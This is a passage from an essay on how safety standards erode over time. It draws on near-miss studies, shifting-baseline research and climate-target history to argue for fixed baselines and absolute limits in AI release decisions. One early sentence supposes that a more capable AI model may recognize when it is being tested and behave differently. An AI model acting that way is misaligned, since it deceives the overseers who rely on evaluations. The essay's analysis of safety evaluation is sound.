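Treating AI releases as repeated trials of one system makes a developer's safety record look stronger than it is, because a new model is a different system with different abilities. An earlier model may never have broken into a computer network only because it lacked the skill. If its successor has the skill, the old record is no evidence that the successor will refrain from using it, or that the safeguards around it will hold. The shuttle had a milder version of this problem, since 24 flights at 53°F or warmer were poor evidence about a launch at 31°F.

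People give a more capable model longer tasks, more access and less supervision, so a tendency that rarely mattered before has more opportunities to cause harm. A more capable model may also be better at recognizing when it is being tested, which would make a clean test result weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

Developers can point to enormous numbers of conversations that ended without harm. These are good evidence about common failures in the model that produced them. But copies of a model share the same flaws, so a million conversations are not a million independent tests, and a new kind of situation could make every copy fail together.

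If a developer trains two models in similar ways, the older model's results are a reasonable first guess about the newer one, to be corrected by running the same tests on it. A long clean record is also some evidence of the developer's competence. But neither the older results nor the record can replace evidence of how the new model behaves on tasks the older one couldn't do.

### Near misses that feel like successes

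Even when a near miss leaves clear evidence of danger, people may count it as a success. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success. Both ratings differed significantly from the rating after a failure, although only chance separated the near miss from the failure.

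In their next experiments, participants chose between a safer and a riskier course of action. In one, everyone saw data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. The near-miss information made people more likely to choose the riskier option.

That choice could have been reasonable, since a danger that has passed several times without harm may be smaller than it seemed. But Dillon and Tinsley concluded that this explanation did not fit well, because people with near-miss information felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. They speculate that the feeling comes from quick association and the estimate from following rules. If they are right, giving a review board the correct probability may not be enough, since its members can accept the number and still feel safe.

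The same researchers have repeated the finding in other settings. Newswise describes their 2011 studies of floods and hurricanes, in which both risk professionals and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) extended the work to further cases, including an oil rig in the path of a storm, and asked why some near misses lead to complacency and others to action. According to an article on PreventionWeb, a United Nations site on disaster risk, the response depends on how people interpret the near miss. When a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city, residents may conclude that the city can withstand hurricanes or that it barely escaped one. Only the second conclusion gives them a reason to prepare.

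Independent replication requires a different team. The closest evidence to that is for outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, which Baron and Hershey demonstrated in 1988. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 people, reproduced the effect, and the researchers found it again when they repeated the experiment. This supports the finding about the project manager's ratings more than the finding about riskier choices.

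Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* cites a study of aftershock warnings after the Loma Prieta earthquake in California, in which residents who had escaped substantial damage tended to expect little harm from later shocks. But *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a survey of agricultural students in Ireland, found that the 106 who had had a close call in the past year generally saw farm work as more dangerous than others did. Students who do riskier work may have more close calls and know that the work is risky. People may also feel they have narrowly escaped when they are nearly hurt themselves, but not when they read about someone else's near miss.

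Together, the studies make the effect credible, but they don't show how large it is in a real safety review. A statistically significant difference can be small, and reading a short scenario by oneself is very different from questioning a colleague who has the data.

A run of clean reports may also mean either that fewer things went wrong or that people recorded fewer of them. A study of NASA described by BYU News found that the agency cataloged near misses better when leaders emphasized safety and the importance of the projects. Columbia's last launch came during a period of low reporting.

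### When a clean record should count

Each success should lower a reasonable estimate of the risk, if only slightly, because success is more likely if a system is safe than if it is dangerous.

A record of successes deserves weight when the system and its conditions of use have stayed the same, and when there have been enough trials for the level of risk being claimed. To support a claim that the risk is below 1 in *N*, about 3*N* trials without a failure are needed. Feynman's estimate for the shuttle's main engines shows how to use a long record that includes failures. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 times in the first half and three times in the second. He took the improvement into account but guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one surprise. At 500 seconds per mission, that made the risk about 1 in 500 per engine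 per mission, before counting the problems engineers already knew about. Management claimed 1 in 100,000 for the engines too.

When failures are too rare or too terrible to count, people have to measure how close each trial came to failing. But that distance may not be a real safety margin. NASA officials claimed a "safety factor of three" for the O-rings because the gas had burned only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in an experiment. Feynman compared this to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge is still standing, but it has no safety factor, because the beam was not designed to crack at all. Unless engineers understood why the rings burned on some flights and not others, they had no reason to expect the next burn to be as shallow.

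*An improved approach for flight readiness assessment* describes a way to combine such measurements with a record of tests and flights. Engineers use a physical model of how each part could fail to calculate a range of failure probabilities, then adjust that range based on the record. A run of successes therefore only adjusts an estimate that already rests on a physical explanation of why the part should hold.

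For AI, a clean record is most useful for common harms from a single, unchanged model. If a million typical sessions pass without a particular harm, and the sessions are independent, the upper bound on its rate is about 3 per million sessions. That may be good enough for a minor harm, though it would still allow about 300 cases in 100 million sessions. For a catastrophe that one release could cause, each release is one trial, and there have been few releases, each with different abilities. Developers have to rely instead on measured margins, such as how far a model falls short of completing a dangerous task or how often it gets past one safeguard before another stops it. If those margins shrink from one release to the next, the absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't justify going ahead.

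## How to keep a fixed point of comparison

Telling whether a safety margin has shrunk requires knowing how large it was at the start. Memory is a poor source for that, even among experts. Pauly's *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995) describes how fisheries scientists measured losses against the already depleted seas of their early careers, so each generation could set a recovery target that the previous one would have considered a failure. Pauly wanted fisheries science to make more use of anecdotes, the old accounts of catches that were rarely included in the data.

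### Two kinds of forgetting

Ten years later, many people accepted the idea, but nobody had tested it quantitatively. Sáenz-Arroyo, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California*, surveyed 108 Mexican fishers from three generations, in waters where fish populations had declined steeply for 60 years. Old fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as young fishers did. On their best day ever, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as young fishers had on theirs.

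Some of this gap would exist even if nobody forgot anything, because old fishers have had more years to see a site decline or have an exceptional day. The stronger evidence is that few young fishers realized large species had ever been common, even though people who remembered them were still alive.

Papworth, Rist and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, distinguish generational amnesia, in which younger people never learn what conditions used to be like, from personal amnesia, in which people forget a change they lived through. They also ask for stricter evidence. Records must show that the environment changed, and the changes people report must be consistent with those records. Otherwise, an old fisher's stories of abundance might be nostalgia.

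A company can reduce generational amnesia by teaching new staff its history, but this doesn't address personal amnesia, because the veterans who teach it may misremember it.

Later research on birds gave mixed results. *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (Jones, Turvey and colleagues, 2020) found evidence of generational amnesia in the public. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020), older participants were more likely to know how the house sparrow and the tree pipit were declining and to support conserving them. This pattern did not appear for the third imperiled species in the study. A few participants knew the current numbers well but remembered no change.

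However, *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome*, which examines the problem in conservation management, reports no significant effect of experience on how abundant people thought birds were, had been or should be. Its analysis suggests that a larger sample might reveal an effect, but probably one too small to matter much in practice. Shifting baselines are therefore a risk but not inevitable, and guarding against them mostly means keeping good records. In Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge*, one of the researchers behind the 2009 study concludes that "Nothing can replace long-term independent monitoring" as a source of baselines.

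### How quickly unusual weather becomes ordinary

People can lose track of a change within a few years, long before a new generation takes over. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) analyzed 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. The researchers counted the posts about weather in each county each week and compared the temperature with that county's average for the same week in 1981–1990. Because some places and seasons had warmed more than others since then, they could see how people with different recent histories reacted to similar temperatures.

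People posted more about the weather when cold weather was unusually cold or when hot, humid weather was unusually hot. But once a county had been 3°C colder than its old average for more than five years in a row, the cold no longer drew extra posts. Moore and colleagues estimate that people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, with years two to four counting most. Heat seemed to lose its novelty even faster, but that estimate is less precise, and including drier places made it more uncertain.

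The researchers also scored the mood of posts that didn't mention weather, and found that extreme temperatures still worsened it after five to ten years of exposure. People had stopped commenting on the temperatures, but they had not simply adapted to them. A drop in complaints is therefore weak evidence that a problem has gone away. If users of an AI system report some risky behavior less often, the developer may have fixed it, or the users may have come to expect it.

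A moving baseline can hide a change of any size. If the temperature rises steadily by *r* degrees a year and people compare it with conditions *L* years earlier, the difference they notice is always *r* × *L*. The difference from a fixed starting year is *r* × *t* after *t* years. With a rise of 0.05°C a year and a baseline five years back, people would notice a difference of 0.25°C in both year 10 and year 80, although the total rise by year 80 would be 4°C.

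Moore and colleagues did a fuller version of this calculation, using 40 simulations of the 21st-century climate under a scenario of very high emissions. The United States became much hotter than it was in 1981–2010, but the average year was only slightly warmer than the shifting baseline, and 26 percent of years were colder than it.

The projection assumes that people will keep updating their expectations at a rate estimated from less than three years of posts. Twitter users are also not typical of the population, and someone can stop posting about the heat while still knowing that summers used to be cooler. There is little reason to expect the same span of two to eight years among people who review AI models, who may see several releases in one year. The finding that what people remark on can be a poor guide to what is hurting them carries over better to AI review.

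### Turning a slow change into a yes-or-no question

A change that people overlook from year to year may be obvious in the right kind of record. Lake Champlain in Vermont used to freeze every winter, but Science News' *Why we fail to notice climate change* reports that a recent freeze was the first in seven years. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues tested whether people take a slow change more seriously when they see it as a yes-or-no record, such as whether a lake froze each winter.

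In one experiment, 799 people each saw one graph about an invented town. Some saw the average winter temperature for each year from 1939 to 2019, and others saw whether the local lake had frozen each year. The researchers generated the graphs in pairs with equally strong trends over time. On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the lake graphs rated the town's climate impact at 7.5 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. The lake group also perceived a larger change in temperature than the group that saw the temperatures.

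The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), reports an effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54), which is small to medium by the usual conventions. The effect persisted when the researchers added a trend line to the temperature graphs and when they used records from five real lakes, where the average ratings were 7.8 and 6.7.

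A follow-up experiment suggested a reason. The underlying change was gradual in every graph, but 73 percent of people who saw lake data thought they saw a point where the pattern shifted, compared with 56 percent of those who saw temperatures. People who saw such a point also gave higher ratings. Yearly ups and downs in a temperature graph can make a slow trend look like ordinary variation, whereas frozen winters in a lake graph become rare and then stop, which looks like an abrupt change.

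Part of the effect is therefore an illusion, so a stronger reaction is not necessarily more accurate. Participants also saw 80 years of data at once, whereas a safety reviewer usually sees one release at a time, and nobody measured whether the graphs led people to act. But Liu and colleagues also recommend defining a clear threshold for unacceptable conditions, which doesn't depend on an illusion. An AI developer could record whether each release stayed within the limit that applied to the first. The record should include the measurements, because a yes or no doesn't show how much margin remains.

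### Evidence against a simple slide

Small steps do not always make people tolerate more. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2017) reports four studies in which severe bribery was less common when people could work up to it than when they could do it at once. In the first, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *When a ‘Golden Opportunity’ to Bribe Arises, It's Hard to Pass Up*, 86 students bid for a construction contract against a rival and could bribe the official who awarded it. Some could secure a complete advantage immediately by inviting the official on a private vacation. Others could start with a banquet, which gave them an advantage in a quarter of the later rounds, and add the vacation afterwards. Both routes cost the same overall, but participants were much more likely to offer the vacation when they could do so in one step.

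Participants in the bribery experiments knew that bribery was wrong and rated the severe kind as worse than the mild kind. The gradual route meant doing wrong twice, which may have been harder to justify than doing it once. The shuttle engineers had no such reason to hesitate, because they believed that each acceptance of damage was within the rules. Because of this difference, the experiments don't refute Vaughan's account of NASA, though they count against the idea that people usually reach serious misconduct by small steps. A developer could also abandon a safeguard in a single decision when a tempting opportunity comes up. Comparison with a fixed baseline would reveal that too, because it shows how far a standard has moved, however many steps it took.

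Standards can also become stricter without anyone deciding to change them. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), Levari and colleagues asked people to pick out the blue dots in a series that ranged from blue to purple. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call purple dots blue. The same thing happened when people judged which faces were threatening and which research proposals were unethical.

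If serious incidents became rare, safety reviewers might start to classify milder ones as serious, and the count could stay level while the danger fell. That error is on the cautious side, but it makes the count useless for judging whether safety has improved.

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) argues that the meaning of "safety" has widened as people have applied the word to AI. Concept creep is the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual expansion of concepts related to harm to milder cases or new kinds of cases. "Bullying", for example, once meant deliberate, repeated aggression by children against weaker children, but now includes unintentional acts and the behavior of adults at work.

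Fearnley and Habli note that safety engineers commonly define a safe system as one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that in AI, people also use "safety" to cover systemic injustice, existential risk and milder effects on mental wellbeing. They attribute this broader use partly to the technology, which can cause harms that older machines could not, and they don't judge whether the change is progress on the whole.

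Their conclusion depends on their choice of baseline. They compare discussions of AI with safety engineering, and acknowledge that some of the difference comes from moving between the two fields. If they had started from early writing about superintelligence, existential risk would have been part of the baseline, and injustice would have looked like the later addition.

The meaning of a term such as "safety" can broaden while a requirement under it becomes weaker. For example, a developer might add mental health and political bias to its safety policy and, in the same revision, allow its models to give more help with weapons. It is therefore important to record the definitions behind a baseline as well as its numbers, and to compare each requirement with its own earlier version.

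### Four comparisons for one AI model

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, test how often their models succeed in 100 attempts at a dangerous hacking task. Alder's first model succeeds 10 times. The companies then take turns releasing models, and each allows its next model up to 2 more successes than the rival's latest. If both use the whole allowance, the scores rise from 10 to 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20, and then to 22 for Alder's fourth model.

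| Alder's fourth model (22) compared with | Score or limit | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Birch's latest model | 20 | +2 |
| Alder's previous model | 18 | +4 |
| Alder's first model | 10 | +12 |
| An absolute limit | 20 | 2 over the limit |

All four comparisons are accurate, but they give very different impressions of the same model.

The previous model is the easiest to compare with, because the developer has both models and can run identical tests on them, which is a good way to find out whether new training has broken a safeguard. But small increases in risk add up, and the previous model may not have been safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related weakness in safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Developers often argue that an AI system is no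 worse than an existing person or machine that nobody formally certified as safe. Companies that build on another firm's model have a further difficulty, because the supplier may update it without notice.

Comparing a model with its rivals gives its marginal risk, the risk that its release adds to what other models and tools already make possible. The case for this comparison is strongest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out an approach developed jointly by Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.AI. It argues that a model adds little risk if it only repeats what people can already get cheaply elsewhere, so withholding it would deprive researchers and defenders of its benefits for very little safety. If Alder canceled its fourth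 model, hackers could still use Birch's, which succeeds 20 times in 100.

This reasoning can be right about every release and still lead to an unacceptable total risk. Alder and Birch each take the other's model as a given, so each release helps to justify the next. Together they have more than doubled the success rate, though neither has ever exceeded the other by more than 2 points. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases across successive releases can compound even when each release looks acceptable, and they want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold for release.

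Open weights make this problem harder to undo. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, so one careless release can permanently raise the baseline risk against which other developers compare their own models. A claim of low marginal risk may also rest on little evidence, since Tse and colleagues note that most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with existing alternatives.

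A dated baseline, such as Alder's first model, shows the total change since then. To keep one, a developer has to preserve the old model and its tests, because a score in an old report is not enough to retest the model when methods improve. But the choice of date is partly arbitrary. Even climate scientists use reference periods ranging from preindustrial times to the most recent 30 years. An AI developer's first model may have been too dangerous already, or so weak that any useful successor looks alarming beside it. If the first model scored zero on some task, the comparison shows that a new ability has appeared but not how much it matters.

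An absolute limit is meant to define how much risk is too much, regardless of what rivals do. It can be combined with a dated baseline, as the 1.5°C limit on global warming is measured from preindustrial temperatures. It also produces the kind of yes-or-no record that Liu and colleagues recommend. But someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and Fearnley and Habli point out that this involves value judgments that have no universal standard. A developer that sets the limit too high will have a clean record even if it does little to reduce risk. The limit also gives no warning as scores rise toward it, because a 19 passes just as a 10 does.

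A developer should make all four comparisons, but the absolute limit should decide whether a model may be released. The dated baseline shows how much of the original margin is left, and comparison with the previous model helps engineers find what went wrong. Marginal risk helps the developer judge whether withholding a model would do any good. If a developer decides to exceed its limit because rivals already have, it should record the decision as a waiver and leave the limit unchanged.

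### When to update a baseline

Keeping a baseline forever can also be a mistake. It should change when a better test replaces the old one, or when new evidence shows that the original limit was too strict or too loose for the danger. A rival's release alone doesn't justify a change, because it doesn't show that the danger is smaller than people thought.

Better defenses can be a good reason to raise a limit. Tse and colleagues set thresholds by weighing a model's abilities, its likely users and the conditions of its use against society's capacity to withstand harm. On this view, a model that is too dangerous to release one year could be acceptable a few years later. For instance, if companies that make DNA to order began checking every order for dangerous sequences, a model's knowledge of biology might pose less risk. But it is easy to claim that society has become more resilient, so a developer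 that raises a limit for this reason should have to show a measured improvement. It should also lower the limit if defenses get worse.

When a test changes, the developer should also run the new one on its old models. Suppose Alder adopts a test that is better at drawing out a model's abilities. Its first model now succeeds 15 times instead of 10, and its fourth succeeds 33 times instead of 22. On both tests, the success rate more than doubles from the first model to the fourth. If Alder ran the new test only on the fourth model and started a new record at 33, later reviewers would not see that rise.

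The limit has to be converted too. Both models score about 1.5 times as high on the new test, so the old limit of 20 corresponds to about 30. Leaving it at 20 would tighten the standard by accident. Setting it at 35 would allow a model that had failed the old test to pass, and anyone who saw only the new figures would think it had passed comfortably.

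## How to hold a long-term target: thirty years of climate policy

A developer that keeps its old tests and converts its old limits will know how far its standard has moved. Climate policy is a good test of whether knowing this is enough to stop the movement. Every government has the same baseline, temperatures before industrialization, and since 2010 the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) has publicly judged the total change by comparing countries' promises with their shared target in a yearly *Emissions Gap Report*. Yet Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a reprint of the latest summary, puts emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes, about the same as the year before. The figure covers all greenhouse gases, each converted into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.

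### Four targets in 23 years

In the 1992 climate convention, governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate but did not say how much interference was dangerous. They have restated the target several times since.

| Agreement | Promise | What happened | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate convention, 1992 | Industrialized countries aim to return emissions to 1990 levels by 2000 | As a group they did, largely because Eastern European economies collapsed | The deadline, to 2008–2012 |
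| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Industrialized countries cut emissions at least 5% below 1990 levels by 2008–2012 | Those that took part in full complied, but the United States never ratified | The accounting, which gave more credit for forests |
| Cancún Agreements, 2010 | Keep warming below 2°C | Countries' pledges for 2020 fell short | The date by which emissions had to peak |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Keep warming well below 2°C and try to limit it to 1.5°C | Current policies lead to 2.8°C by 2100 | The date when steep cuts begin, and how far temperatures may pass 1.5°C before returning |

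The Kyoto Protocol shows that countries can meet a target without achieving its purpose. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period*, found that all 36 countries that took part in full complied, although nine of them emitted more than their limits and made up the difference with credits from abroad. But according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), global emissions grew by an average of 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015, which adds up to an increase of about half. The protocol set no limits for developing countries, where most of the growth took place.

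The temperature target became stricter in 2015, but the conditions under which experts called a target achievable became looser. The political scientist Oliver Geden criticized this loosening for the 2°C target in *Climate advisers must maintain integrity* (2015). In 2007, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, had indicated that emissions must peak by 2015 to meet it. The IPCC's next assessment included scenarios in which the world met the target even though emissions in 2030 were still above then-current levels, because they fell very fast afterward. Geden argued that politicians wanted to hear that there was still time, and that advisers kept finding assumptions that let them say so.

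In *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, McLaren and Markusson (2020) divide the history of climate policy into five phases, each with its own way of expressing the target and its own hopes for technology, from nuclear power to the removal of carbon dioxide from the air. They argue that each new promise made it easier to put off cutting emissions. The history fits this account, but it is hard to show from it that the promises caused the delay, because governments that had already decided to wait would also have welcomed a technology that seemed to make waiting safe.

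### How a carbon budget works

Warming is roughly proportional to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. A carbon budget is the amount they can still emit before warming reaches a chosen limit. If each billion tonnes adds *k* degrees and the world is *D* degrees below the limit, the remaining budget is *D*/*k* billion tonnes.

UNEP estimates that five years of emissions at the current rate add about 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and raise peak warming by about 0.1°C, so *k* is roughly 0.0005°C per billion tonnes. Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century* puts warming so far at about 1.4°C. That leaves 0.1°C before the 1.5°C limit, or a budget of about 200 billion tonnes. At 40 billion tonnes a year, the budget would last five years, or ten if emissions fell in a straight line to zero. Actual estimates also have to allow for other gases and for uncertainty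 about *k*.

Suppose a model assumes that people will remove 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air by 2100. In that model, they can emit 520 billion tonnes instead of 200 and still finish the century within the budget. Emitting that much would take 13 years at the current rate, or could take 26 if emissions fell in a straight line to zero. In the meantime, the temperature passes the limit, which climate scientists call *overshoot*, and it comes back down only if someone builds an industry to remove the carbon dioxide.

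A target defined this way is very hard to officially miss. Whatever the temperature is in 2040 or 2060, a modeler can assume more carbon removal later in the century and find a path back to the target. Physical limits should eventually prevent this, but people may not agree on where those limits are.

UNEP's figure of 320 billion tonnes comes from the most favorable path to 1.5°C that it still considers possible. That is about eight years of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, and UNEP calls removal on that scale uncertain. According to Eos' *The world will overshoot 1.5C and must now remove carbon*, only 12 projects that take carbon from the air and store it underground have succeeded so far. In *Global warming will exceed 1.5 degree limit, UN says in report*, the climate scientist Rob Jackson told Borenstein that removal is our best hope but "absolutely not" likely.

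Once the world has passed 1.5°C, getting back will almost certainly require carbon removal. But it is a mistake to spend the extra budget that removal would allow before the removal exists. Publishing every budget both without and with the assumed removal (200 and 520 billion tonnes in this example) would show how much of the budget depends on it.

### From staying below 1.5°C to returning to it

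Official language about the 1.5°C limit changed quickly. In 2024, UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, warned that without much more action the target would "be dead within a few years", Scientific American reported. By November 2025, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called a temporary overshoot "now inevitable", in a statement carried by Qazinform's *World ‘very likely’ to exceed 1.5C climate goal in next decade*. In September 2026, a UNEP report said the task was now to limit how far and how long temperatures exceed 1.5°C. Debra Roberts, one of its authors, said "the rules of the game are now changing" in The Irish Times' *Battle to halt global heating at 1.5 degrees is lost* (2026).

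The Emissions Gap Report of October 2026 quantified this change. UNEP's earlier path to 1.5°C allowed an overshoot of less than 0.1°C and assumed that steep cuts began in 2020. On the new path, cuts begin from 2025 levels, and warming has a 66 percent chance of peaking at no more than 1.7–1.8°C and about a 50 percent chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. If countries carry out all their pledges, emissions in 2035 will be 16 billion tonnes above the new path, compared with 25 billion tonnes above the old one. UNEP's change of path therefore shrank the gap by more than a third.

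UNEP had a good reason to change the path, because cuts can no longer start in 2020. It also published both gaps, so readers can see how much of the difference comes from the new path. Because of the later start, emissions now have to fall by 5.7 percent a year until 2035, compared with 5.0 percent on the previous path, and most of the new path's first year had passed by the time the report came out.

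But no new evidence suggests that 1.5°C of warming is safer than people thought. Treating 1.8°C as the new limit would erode the target, but recording the breach and planning a return to 1.5°C would not. The two are easy to confuse in practice. The research institute Climate Analytics, in *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026), criticized the September report for saying little about phasing out fossil fuels.

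Estimates of past emissions can change as well. Mail & Guardian's *Off target* (2025) gives UNEP's estimate for 2024 as 57.7 billion tonnes. A year later, UNEP put 2025 at 58.4 billion and called that a slight fall, because it had raised its estimate for 2024 to about 58.5 billion. Anyone who compared the two reports' headline figures would have seen a rise of 1.2 percent.

### The Paris ratchet

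Under the Paris Agreement, each country writes its own pledge and submits a new one every five years. The agreement states that each pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the last, so countries are not supposed to weaken their targets. Governments also review their collective progress every five years. A committee oversees compliance but cannot impose penalties.

The third round of pledges was due in 2025. By the end of September that year, only 60 countries, accounting for 63 percent of global emissions, had submitted or announced targets for 2035, and no member of the G20 group of large economies had strengthened its target for 2030. About two-thirds of all countries have now submitted new pledges. If they keep them, emissions will be 11 to 15 percent lower in 2035 than in 2025, but the new path to 1.5°C requires a cut of 45 percent. The pledges added since the previous year made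 a negligible difference to projected warming, according to *New UN report lays out emissions cuts needed for return to 1.5°C* (2026) by IIASA, a research institute that contributed to UNEP's report.

The rule is weak partly because it compares each pledge only with the country's previous one. A country whose existing policies will cut emissions by 20 percent can pledge 10 percent, then 15 percent five years later, and obey the rule both times without doing anything new. Some governments did something similar. The Nation (Thailand)'s *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025) reports that the new pledges from Russia and Turkey appeared less ambitious than the policies those countries already had, and that analysts thought China could easily reach its target of cutting emissions by at least 7 percent by 2035.

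The ratchet also doesn't bind a country that leaves the Paris Agreement. Under President Biden, the United States pledged to cut emissions by at least 61 percent from 2005 levels by 2035. President Trump abandoned the pledge and took the country out of the agreement in January 2026. He has also rolled back clean energy policies and promoted fossil fuels. US emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, as electricity demand grew and coal power recovered.

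Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) explains that the gap between countries' pledges and their policies narrowed, mainly because UNEP replaced the US pledge with projections from US policies after the American exit. Otherwise there was little progress. The same could happen with any voluntary standard, since average compliance improves when the worst performer drops out.

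In November 2026, the annual climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, ended without an overall agreement. Vasilopoulos, in *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels*, calls this the first such failure since Copenhagen in 2009. According to Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal*, the last draft reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal and acknowledged that the world would exceed it. The draft left out fossil fuels, although governments had agreed in Dubai in 2023 to move away from them. The European Union and several other countries refused to sign. Ireland's climate minister, Darragh O'Brien, said they would not accept "negotiating backward in time".

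Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union and report that many developing countries would have accepted the draft despite its flaws. On either account, the Dubai commitment survived because these conferences decide by consensus, so a few determined governments can stop the others from weakening or strengthening an earlier text. Governments in Antalya also failed to agree on guidance on what future pledges should contain.

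### The UK's climate law

The UK's Climate Change Act of 2008 requires the government to set a legal cap on national emissions for each five-year period, about 12 years before the period begins. The Act calls these caps carbon budgets too, although they are limits the government chooses, not estimates of what the climate can bear. An independent Climate Change Committee recommends the level of each cap and reports on progress every year. The government can choose a different level, but it must publish its reasons. It can change a cap later only if the circumstances behind it have changed significantly, and only after consulting the committee.

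The results are better than those of the Paris ratchet. The country stayed within its first three caps, which covered 2008 to 2022, and its emissions are now about half their 1990 level. Parliament also tightened the 2050 target from an 80 percent cut to net zero, which means removing as much greenhouse gas as the country emits. However, it is hard to say how much the Act achieved by itself, because the financial crisis and the pandemic made the early caps easier to meet, and cheap gas and European rules helped to drive out coal.

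Courts have given the Act some force. In 2022 and again in 2024, the High Court ruled that the government's plans for meeting future caps were unlawful, partly because ministers had too little information about whether the policies would work. The judges made the government write a better plan, but that alone does not reduce emissions.

The latest cap also followed the Act's procedure. The committee recommended an 87 percent cut from 1990 levels by 2040 (Carbon Brief, *CCC*, 2025). In June 2026, the government proposed a cap at that level for 2038–2042, with the committee's endorsement (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, *Energy security, jobs and investment boost through climate action*). It did so even though the Conservatives and Reform UK had both promised to drop net zero policies (Beament, *Government commits to 87% cut in UK’s climate emissions by 2040*). Still, a cap that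 begins in 2038 requires little from the ministers who set it, and they will be judged on it, if at all, long after they have left office.

Political support for the Act has weakened. Parliament can repeal it by an ordinary majority, and in October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, said her party would do so if it won a majority at the next election. Ward (2025) disputes her announcement point by point in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*. A year later, the chancellor, John Healey, announced a "new course on energy" that focuses on keeping bills low during a global energy crisis, according to Carbon Brief's *UK budget 2026* (2026). Carbon Brief's *CCC* (2026) reported that the committee had argued in June that faster electrification was the best way to lower bills, so a government can pursue low bills without loosening the caps.

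That is a real limit, but a party that wants to end the standard has to announce it, defend it in an election and win a vote. NASA's managers could change their standard for the O-rings in a review meeting. The Act does much less to stop slower erosion, in which ministers keep every cap but delay the policies needed to meet them. The committee can point out the delay and campaigners can sue, but neither can pass the policies.

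### Why projected warming has fallen

One argument against calling all this a failure is that projected warming has fallen. Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* reports that, according to UNEP, the world was heading for 3 to 3.5°C of warming this century when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. The estimate for current policies is now 2.8°C. Dawn gives the earlier figure as around 4°C, which would make the improvement about 1.2°C instead of 0.2 to 0.7°C. The methods have also changed over the years, but both starting figures show a decline.

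Recent progress is less encouraging.

| Emissions Gap Report | Warming under current policies | Warming if countries keep their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

A third of the improvement in 2025 came from a change in UNEP's method, as Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* points out. The outlook then worsened in 2026, which UNEP attributes to the American withdrawal and higher estimates of past emissions.

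Emissions have grown by 0.8 percent a year since 2016, about half the earlier rate. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others added 7.2 billion. Total emissions stayed level in 2025, but partly because wildfires released less carbon than in 2024. Fossil fuel emissions still rose, so it is too early to call the year a turning point.

Much of the improvement comes from technology that spread faster than almost anyone predicted. Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, says in Hindustan Times' *If current policies continue, warming could reach 2.8°C within this century* (2026) that solar power has grown seven times faster than people expected a decade ago. IIASA quotes Sophie Boehm of the World Resources Institute, who co-led a chapter of UNEP's report, as saying that renewable energy is the only area of climate action already on track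 for 2030.

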